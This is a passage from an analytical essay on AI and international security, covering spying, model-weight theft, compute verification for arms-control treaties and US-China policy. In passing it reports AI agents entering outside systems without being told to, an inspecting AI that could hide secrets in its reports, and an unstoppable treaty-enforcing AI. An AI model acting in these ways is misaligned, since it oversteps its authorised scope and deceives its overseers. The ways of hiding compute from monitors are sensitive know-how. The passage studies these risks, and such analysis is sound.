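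The price of an attempt may matter more to a secret service than the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. If an agency spent that much on each real network and got into only one in a hundred, each success would cost about $17,000 in computing. The 99 failures might be a bigger problem than the expense, because each would give defenders a chance to notice the attack.

Attacks outside the laboratory fit this pattern. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. Defenders can use AI too. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building a national defence system that uses AI, though ITPro's *AI is getting better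 at security* reports that this may take five years.

### Stolen models and shorter leads

Training an advanced AI takes huge amounts of computing, but the result is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A rival that copies this file can run the model without repeating the training.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put the companies at level two or three, but this judgement rests on studies from 2024 and 2025, and some companies may have improved since. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. This may require only an ordinary customer account.

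Theft can shorten a technological lead, as it did in the first nuclear arms race. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, largely a copy, was tested in 1949 and ended the American monopoly after four years. Historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet project by one or two years.

Some of the lead in AI disappears without any theft, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Haigh, citing AISI, put these models four to six months behind the best ones and expected them to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027.

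A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became very fast. Suppose a rival steals a new model every six months and needs two months to get it running. It would then be between two and eight months behind. If a century of progress happened in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, eight months would bring as much progress as nearly seven years do now. The rival would also need chips, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model.

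Theft therefore makes conquest by one state less likely, which weakens the first premise of the argument against separate armies. It could also make it easier for states to agree on restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, two equal states had less reason to race when the loser kept part of the prize. A state that could count on stealing the winner's AI would keep part of the prize even if it lost.

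Once a race is under way, however, theft makes the race more dangerous, because a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer precautions without being overtaken. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, if theft cut the lead over a bitter enemy from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 per cent.

### Secret projects and worst-case guesses

Governments can learn a lot about a rival's AI when its developers release it. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). They could not have assessed a model kept inside a Chinese military laboratory. China likewise has to guess at the abilities of models that American companies have not released.

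Such guesses can be badly wrong even with good access. AISI tests some models before their public release, yet it wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A foreign agency without that access would probably do worse. An agency that fears underestimating its rival, as AISI underestimated the models, may overcorrect and assume that the rival is further ahead than the evidence shows.

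American planners overestimated a rival in this way in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its missile programme but kept the details secret, and some American analysts predicted that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. This supposed "missile gap" helped to justify a large American build-up, although the Soviet Union had very few of these missiles at the time.

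An agency can also report a threat that doesn't exist because its government has told it to look for one. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet secret service, ordered its officers abroad to report signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues in London sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe them. AI could repeat this failure on a larger scale. A model that invents discoveries for hackers may also invent evidence of a secret AI project for an analyst who expects to find one.

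Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, has described it as an early adopter of AI. She has also urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, and said no nation can make the technology safe alone. Her service exists to discover secrets, so her call for openness suggests she does not expect spying to be enough.

### Attacks without a clear author

AI may make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Investigators often recognise a group by the programs it has written or its working habits, but the operators in the Anthropic case relied mostly on free, widely used tools and had an AI do most of the work. Anthropic caught them because they were using its service. An agency that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would leave no record with an AI company. Anthropic's public account also does not explain how the company connected the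 group to the Chinese state, so other governments cannot use that account to check the conclusion.

The skill shown in a break-in can also help the victim identify who did it. Suppose a rival state carries out five break-ins a year of a certain quality, and everyone else together carries out one. A victim who can judge only the quality should be 83 per cent sure that the rival was responsible. If AI lets the others carry out 20 a year of that quality, the figure falls to 20 per cent. A third country could exploit this uncertainty to turn two rivals against each other.

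In November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Within days the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but the government did not say who was responsible. A government would be under far more pressure to name a culprit quickly if an attack hit a missile-warning system rather than benefit appointments.

Operators may also lose control of what they start. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, in 2017. It spread to companies around the world, including Russian ones. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent can choose its own route, perhaps from a supplier's network into a military one. An operator who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of its work may not notice. Booz Allen Hamilton notes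 that AI agents have already entered outside systems without being told to. A victim may therefore mistake an accident for an attack by a state.

### Spying that reassures

Good intelligence can also show that a feared danger does not exist. By September 1961, photographs from the first American spy satellites had helped reduce the estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians also often credit Gordievsky's reports with convincing Western leaders that the Soviets sincerely feared an attack, which encouraged those leaders to act less threateningly.

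Satellites later made arms control possible between governments that did not trust each other. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither agreement provided for inspectors on the other side's territory. Each government checked the other mainly with satellites, which could photograph missile silos and large radars.

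Article XII of the ABM Treaty protected this kind of spying. It allowed each side to use its "national technical means of verification", a diplomatic phrase for satellites and other remote sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them through deliberate concealment. The interim agreement contained the same rules. Two hostile states had accepted that each was safer if the other could see certain things. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build larger missile defences.

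However, satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the interim agreement did not limit their number. Both sides later put several warheads on each missile. Satellite photographs of data centres would likewise not show what is inside. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. It could, for example, compare years of satellite pictures with records of chip sales and electricity use.

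When a government's spies find nothing, how much that should reassure it depends on how likely they were to find something. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has a secret superintelligence project, and its spies search without success. If they had a 50 per cent chance of finding such a project, the probability that it exists falls only to 11 per cent. If they had a 95 per cent chance, it falls to about 1 per cent. In the earlier example of when arming is sensible, a state that stood to lose 1,000 points by being unprepared should arm if the danger was above about 2.5 per cent. That state should therefore arm after the first search but not after the second.

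### When knowledge invites attack

The intelligence that ended fears of a missile gap also made an attack on the Soviet Union easier to imagine. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen wrote a study of a small surprise strike on Soviet nuclear forces. The strike looked feasible because the Soviet Union had so few weapons and the Americans now knew where many of them were. Kennedy did not order it. Soviet leaders had foreseen this kind of danger in 1955, when they rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan to let the two countries fly over each other's territory, calling it a cover for spying.

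By 1972 the same kind of photograph was much less threatening to the Soviet Union. It had more than a thousand missiles, many in hardened silos and others on submarines that satellites could not follow. It could let the Americans count its launchers because its survival no longer depended on their ignorance. Intelligence is most reassuring when the state being watched could still retaliate despite what its rival has learned. If AI enabled an attacker to follow submarines and mobile launchers, relations between nuclear powers could again resemble those of 1961.

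Accurate spying can reassure a government that its rival is a year behind. But if it reveals an intelligence explosion in the rival's laboratory, the government has a reason to attack before it is too late. Less accurate spying might have kept the peace in that case, but it would have left the government unprepared.

The way a government gets its information also matters, because some methods would let it do damage:

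| Method | What it can show | What else it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | The location, size and growth of data centres | Choosing targets |
| Intercepted messages | Plans and orders | Deceiving the people who sent them |
| A source inside an AI company | How capable the AI is and what its owners intend | Stealing or tampering with the model |
| A break-in to the company's network | Test results and the model itself | Theft, tampering or deletion |
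| A break-in to nuclear command systems | Warning of an attack | Blocking an order to retaliate |

A victim that finds an intruder in its network usually cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma. A state that found an intruder in its nuclear command system might conclude that a first strike was about to begin, even if the intruder only wanted to make sure that the state was not about to launch one itself.

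### Which roles states could tolerate

There is a serious argument that advanced AI makes secret services untenable. They would steal advanced models, shrinking the lead that gives a careful front-runner time to take precautions, and frighten rivals with break-ins that look like preparations for war. Their AI agents might start a crisis that no government had ordered. AI would also make their own officers and files easier to expose. On this view, states would do better to open their AI programmes and abolish their secret services, which make states suspicious of one another.

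A state that gave up its intelligence service would find it harder to check on other states, and cheap AI would make a small hidden service more powerful. Intelligence services also become more useful as AI becomes more important, since governments will want to know about unannounced projects. The evidence for limiting what secret services do is much stronger than the evidence for abolishing them.

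States can most easily tolerate being watched from outside, by satellite or through public records, and they could protect this kind of monitoring with a rule like Article XII. Break-ins to nuclear command systems are the hardest to tolerate, because the information is rarely worth the risk of a mistaken war. Spying inside AI companies is difficult to judge. It can reveal what a model can do, which satellites can't, but it also gives the spy a chance to steal or sabotage the model. Deterrence by sabotage would need this access ("Preventive war and sabotage against a rival's AI programme"). Inspections might provide some of the same information with less danger, if states could agree on them ("Whether states could agree on limits and verify them").

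States have tried to rule out one kind of spying while allowing the rest. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies, but the agreement did not cover political and military spying. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American companies for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. A similar rule for AI would be harder to write, because the same stolen model weights could serve as a company's product or help an army plan an attack.

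## Whether states could agree on limits and verify them

Two governments that limited their arms would both save money, yet few have agreed to do it. A government could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival's inspectors go anywhere. Governments refuse, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base.

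### Enough openness to reassure, but not too much

Let *t* be the chance that monitoring would catch a state cheating. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack its rival, or out-arm it, than keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if

*t*(needed) ≤ *t*(safe),

where *t*(needed) is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating and *t*(safe) is the highest that a state can allow without exposing itself.

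Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating successfully and lose 30 if its rival caught it. On average, it would lose by cheating if the chance of detection were above 25 per cent. If successful cheating would gain it 270 instead, that chance would have to be above 90 per cent. A state that thinks it can safely accept only inspections with a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating could sign an agreement in the first case but not the second.

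Spies and satellites provide some monitoring without the other side's help, and sometimes that is enough. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspectors, but Britain feared they would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", as its navy minister described the country's depleted stocks of war material.

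The same problem contributed to a war in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

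Better design can sometimes make inspections safe enough. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, negotiators settled on more limited access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

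Coe and Vaynman also find that states could always reach a deal, however much they stood to gain by breaking it, if monitoring exposed any cheating at once and revealed nothing else. The honest side would then be no worse off than if it had never signed. Even a gain as large as superintelligence therefore does not rule out an agreement. But a state that had dismantled its own AI programme would need time to rebuild it before it could respond to cheating.

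### Chips with many uses

AI resembles aircraft more than battleships, because companies, armies and universities use the same kinds of chips. Katzke and Futerman apply a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about technologies with both civilian and military uses. If outsiders can't easily tell the uses apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is used throughout the economy and the army, closer inspection exposes more secrets. Both problems apply to AI in general.

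Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to control. It would need the very largest data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet because it doesn't exist. States could also keep military AI in separate buildings that inspectors don't visit. But companies use the same data centres to train their next commercial models, so an inspector would have to decide when an ordinary product had become a step towards superintelligence.

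*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares what states could verify now with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already check a project that pools their resources. They could not yet check compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but the researchers expect they could after five years. Even then, states could only partly verify compliance with rules for AI-enabled weapons, because such weapons move around and armies keep their details secret. A treaty might therefore stop a race to superintelligence while leaving national armies free to use the AI they already have.

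### What states could check

Monitoring could begin where companies make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these few sites could register each new AI chip and follow it to an approved data centre. They could miss chips stolen on the way, and the register would not cover powerful graphics cards made for video games.

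Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a yardstick, draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

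Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A data centre drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about a hundred H100s, would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A state could also falsify the records or refuse to hand them over.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check this without exposing a company's or an army's data:

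1. A device in the data centre turns the data passing through it into short codes. Any change to the data would produce a different code.
2. The operator later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Each government sees the result but not the other's data.

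Some AI chips already have features that could produce these codes. New features would take years to reach enough chips, and a rival could not easily confirm that they had no hidden purpose. Separate devices on the network cables might take only months to design and build, and older factories could make them in a way that both sides could check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic on these cables. It covers only declared chips, so finding undeclared ones would require other methods.

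Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run to check the declared results. If 5 per cent of the parts were falsely declared, checking 100 parts would find at least one false one 99 per cent of the time. If only 0.1 per cent were, it would find one about 10 per cent of the time. Spot checks would therefore probably catch a large secret project hidden inside a declared one, but miss a small experiment.

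Inspectors on site could look for unregistered cables and chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a judgement that the most thorough audits, which would include destroying sample chips to examine them, are not yet feasible. If an army runs its targeting software in the next room, its commanders will worry, as Saddam's guards did, that inspectors could learn secrets useful to an enemy.

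Whistle-blowers might reveal a site that every device and inspector had missed. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 99 per cent chance of being exposed that year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent. A police state could lower that chance further, and so could AI that replaced most of the staff.

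Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that these methods need significant further research before states could confidently rely on them. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because their scheme allows for fast progress in algorithms and for training spread over many small sites. But the scheme still depends on knowing where those sites are, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the part of verification most likely to fail.

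### How small a hidden project could be

How much hidden computing matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, four of which limit the number of calculations in a training run. The strictest is a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would forbid runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would set it at 10²⁷ and require licences for runs of 10²⁵ or more. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the MIRI limit.

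An H100 does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, a hidden site would take this long to reach each limit:

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Usually, unless someone disguised it |
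| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes, unless someone disguised it very well |

Satellites are a good way to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, because a site too small for them to notice would need decades to exceed it. They are much less useful for a limit of 10²⁴, which the chips in one container could reach within a year. Enforcing a limit that low depends much more on tracking chips and on reports from insiders.

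Better algorithms make the problem worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run that needed 10,000 chips at the start of a treaty would need about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. By then it would nearly fit in the container. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

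A treaty could slow this decline by restricting research. The MIRI draft would restrict dangerous AI research and monitor where AI researchers work. These rules would place a heavy burden on science and be harder to verify than chip counts, since a useful idea can fit on a sheet of paper.

States have a strong reason to act early, though. If inspectors registered every new chip, states would only have to find the hidden chips that existed when the treaty began, and those would eventually wear out. Every year without registration adds to the number of chips that someone could hide.

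### Who enforces, and what happens to a cheat

The proposals also differ in how they would deal with a breach:

| | What it forbids | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Projects to build superintelligence | Each state, using satellites, whistle-blowers, outside auditors and devices on chips | Rivals start racing again, with a greater risk of war |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ calculations | Inspectors with continuing access to registered data centres | Inspectors cut the power to chips whose use they cannot verify |

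The MIRI draft would put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. Chip factories would have to stop production if inspectors could not track their output. Some of the draft's supporters see it as part of a larger plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would then use it to halt such work, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that it was safe to resume. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is hard to arrange, delays the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

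The other two proposals with high limits, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, include remote kill switches for chips. But Aguirre, like Al Ramiah and colleagues, lists no measures for finding hidden data centres. Kill switches would do little to control older chips that don't have them.

Katzke and Futerman think that states would need little enforcement, because in a stag hunt neither state gains by racing if the other holds back ("Whether states gain by racing to superintelligence"). In the worked game, a state held back if it was at least 86 per cent sure that its rival would too. A state that initially sees a one-in-five chance that its rival is cheating would be reassured enough by a clean inspection, provided the inspection had a one-in-three chance of finding a secret project if there was one. If losing the race would be as bad as winning would be good, the inspection would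 need a 73 per cent chance of finding it.

Their argument fails if one government still thinks it would gain by racing alone. Then someone has to deter it from cheating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This threat might work against a small state, but against a nuclear power it has all the problems of deterrence by sabotage ("Preventive war and sabotage against a rival's AI programme").

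Governments may also fail to act when they find a breach. Writers at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argue that the United States often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. Taking five years to respond would be far too slow if a secret AI project could finish in months.

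Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, claiming that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to change it. But states with opposed aims can share an interest in limiting a particular danger. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Washington and Beijing might likewise agree to prevent anyone, including themselves, from obtaining superintelligence, even if they agreed on little else.

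### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

States could also agree to share the gains from superintelligence, whoever builds it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. Before it is clear who will win, a state with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share.

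A guaranteed fifth of the world's wealth and power and a 20 per cent chance of all of it give a state the same share on average, but the state may care much more about its first fifth than about its last. Suppose a share four times as large is only twice as valuable to it, so that the value of a share is its square root. The guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2.

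More generally, a state in this example that has a chance *p* of winning will accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*². If two rivals have chances of 60 and 40 per cent, the first will accept anything above 36 per cent and the second anything above 16, which leaves 48 per cent to bargain over. If the leader's chance rises to 95 per cent, it will demand at least 90 per cent. Once it is certain to win, it has no reason to share. A government that wants domination for its own sake may have no reason to share even when it could lose.

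This bargain has the same commitment problem that can start a preventive war, because a winner with a superintelligence could refuse to hand over the shares it promised.

Even so, signing might carry little risk. With five equal rivals, each has a 20 per cent chance of winning whether or not they sign, so if the winner later breaks its promise, the others are no worse off than if they had never signed. Signing is riskier when a state gives something up in return. Suppose one of the five slows its own project, and this cuts its chance of winning to 5 per cent if the bargain collapses. In the example, it should sign only if it thinks the risk of collapse is below about 62 per cent.

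A bargain would be safer if the winner still needed the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A winner that relied on foreign factories for its next chips could lose access to them by cheating. But this would reassure China only if part of the supply chain were in Chinese hands. The protection would also last only until the winner's AI could build chip factories itself.

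### Whether AI could keep promises or secrets

AI could make a treaty less intrusive by doing some of the inspection. An AI in the neutral data centre could read a military laboratory's records, report whether the laboratory had broken the rules, and then be deleted, whereas a human inspector would remember whatever else the records contained. Like the sensor at the missile factory, this would raise *t*(safe), the amount of monitoring that a state can accept.

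Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI. Either might suspect that the other had trained it to overlook certain violations or to hide secrets in its reports. They could examine its code and test it on cases whose answers they knew, and each government could keep some of its tests secret. The neutral data centre would also be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, because it would handle both countries' most sensitive data.

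Making a promise binding is harder. Two governments could each put some of their forces under an AI designed to uphold the treaty. Codes like the ones that record training could show that the AI in use was the one they had examined, but not how it would behave in a situation that nobody had tested. Neither government could be allowed the means to switch the AI off or bypass it, because a government that had them would be bound only as long as it chose. If the AI turned out to be flawed, the same safeguard would leave both governments unable to stop it. If it worked, they would have pooled part of their armed force, which the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary ("What could replace separate national armies").

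### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch offered to put atomic weapons under international control. A new authority would control the raw materials and run all dangerous atomic work. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

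The Soviet Union refused and proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the controls later. Hatz cites research that attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, secrecy, American domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

The plan also fits Coe and Vaynman's condition. Inspectors travelling around the Soviet Union would have found targets for the United States, which already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. The Soviet Union could therefore safely accept very little openness, but without thorough inspections, the Americans could not be sure that nobody was building a bomb in secret.

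The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, did better. According to an account that Hatz cites, it became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to win a large lead in AI and then offer rivals a safety regime. A rival may see that offer as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's, especially if the leader keeps its best systems until everyone else has opened their laboratories to inspectors. Two countries with roughly equal AI might find it easier to agree, but a close race also gives them less time to negotiate.

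### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. They signed it in 2010. In 2021 they extended it for five years without conditions, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year, and they carried out hundreds before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Perry World House names that war and American concern about China's growing nuclear arsenal as key obstacles to extending the treaty. The two countries still knew how to count each other's missiles, but verification, which had made the limits possible, could not preserve them once the politics changed.

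Perry World House doubts that arms control designed for two superpowers can work for three. It also sees advantages in starting with an agreement on military uses of AI. Armies are likely to adopt AI slowly, so an agreement would have time to work. The standards that companies use to test AI are already partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

Those advantages are greater for military uses of AI than for a limit on training. A treaty between the United States and China on training ("How the United States and China have behaved so far" covers their talks) would soon have to include other countries, because more of them could afford a forbidden training run. If the computing needed for such a run continued to fall by two-thirds each year, one that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $12 million after four years, even if chips got no cheaper.

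## How the United States and China have behaved so far

The third premise of the argument against separate armies is that states under anarchy arm, hide their work and hurry. The United States and China have no treaty limiting AI, so each has been free to do all three.

### What a race would look like

A government racing to build superintelligence before its rival would probably act as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. It would take charge of the research, spend whatever the work needed and keep the results secret. It would also try to keep the materials from its rival, and prepare its army to use whatever the project produced. A government holding back would warn others about dangerous systems, accept limits on what it built and let foreigners check that it was complying.

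Heavy corporate spending on data centres and military purchases of AI are weak evidence of a race to superintelligence, because companies spend this way during any AI boom and armies buy most useful inventions. State control and deep secrecy would be stronger evidence, because businesses normally choose their own projects and advertise them.

### Who directs the work and who pays

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration declared that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. Most of the plan's 90 or so measures were meant to help companies, for instance by cutting regulation and speeding up permits for data centres. The administration also told agencies to test advanced models for national security risks and to support research on controlling AI.

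The plan did not set up a government project to build superintelligence. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended something close to one, a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. A year later, President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that programme is meant to apply AI to scientific research.

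In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mostly aims to get factories, hospitals and public offices to use AI. The latest five-year plan uses more combative language, calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

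Most of the money for AI in both countries comes from companies. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced that they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The next month the Chinese firm Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. The American project would therefore spend roughly seven times as much a year. The Chinese state has also backed a fund that aims to raise about a trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies, but over twenty years, which does not suggest a crash programme. The two company announcements do not show how much each country is spending in total, and Chinese firms might have spent more if they could have bought better chips.

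### Chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next two years. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would permit sales of the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent.

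Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips under the controls could still rent them in a third country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, closed much of this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 of them.

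At the rate used earlier for hidden data centres, 760 such chips would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ calculations, about half the estimate for training GPT-4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run a business or train a modest model. It might rent that many in several places, but the rule treats linked data centres as one, so it is hard to combine them for a single large training run.

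BIS also required licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have rationed chips to most of the world. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that the government was split. The rule came into force on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

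A government convinced that the first superintelligence would let its owner rule the world would be unlikely to allow sales of the chips needed to build one to its main rival in exchange for a quarter of the price. American policy makes more sense if officials disagree about what controls on chip sales should achieve. Those who favour sales argue that China will develop its own chips more slowly if it relies on American ones, while those who oppose them want to keep as much computing power as possible out of Chinese hands.

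China's response is also hard to reconcile with an all-out race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but there had been "a paucity of orders". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his explanation that China wants to build its own chip industry and is "probably many years behind". A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would buy every chip it could get, but one that wanted to be independent in ten years might accept slower progress now. Bessent had just defended the controls, so he had a reason to play down demand for American chips, and smugglers have supplied some chips that don't appear in official orders.

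China has also withheld inputs from the United States. In December 2024 it banned exports there of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It later suspended the ban until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It has also threatened to retaliate for the new chip rule.

### Military programmes

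For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them their own budget section. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft. In July 2025, the Pentagon also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force. It also asked the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI does what its operators intend. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the same trade between speed and safety. But the strategy deals with military uses of AI that companies have mostly already built, so the risks it accepts are smaller than those of rushing to build superintelligence.

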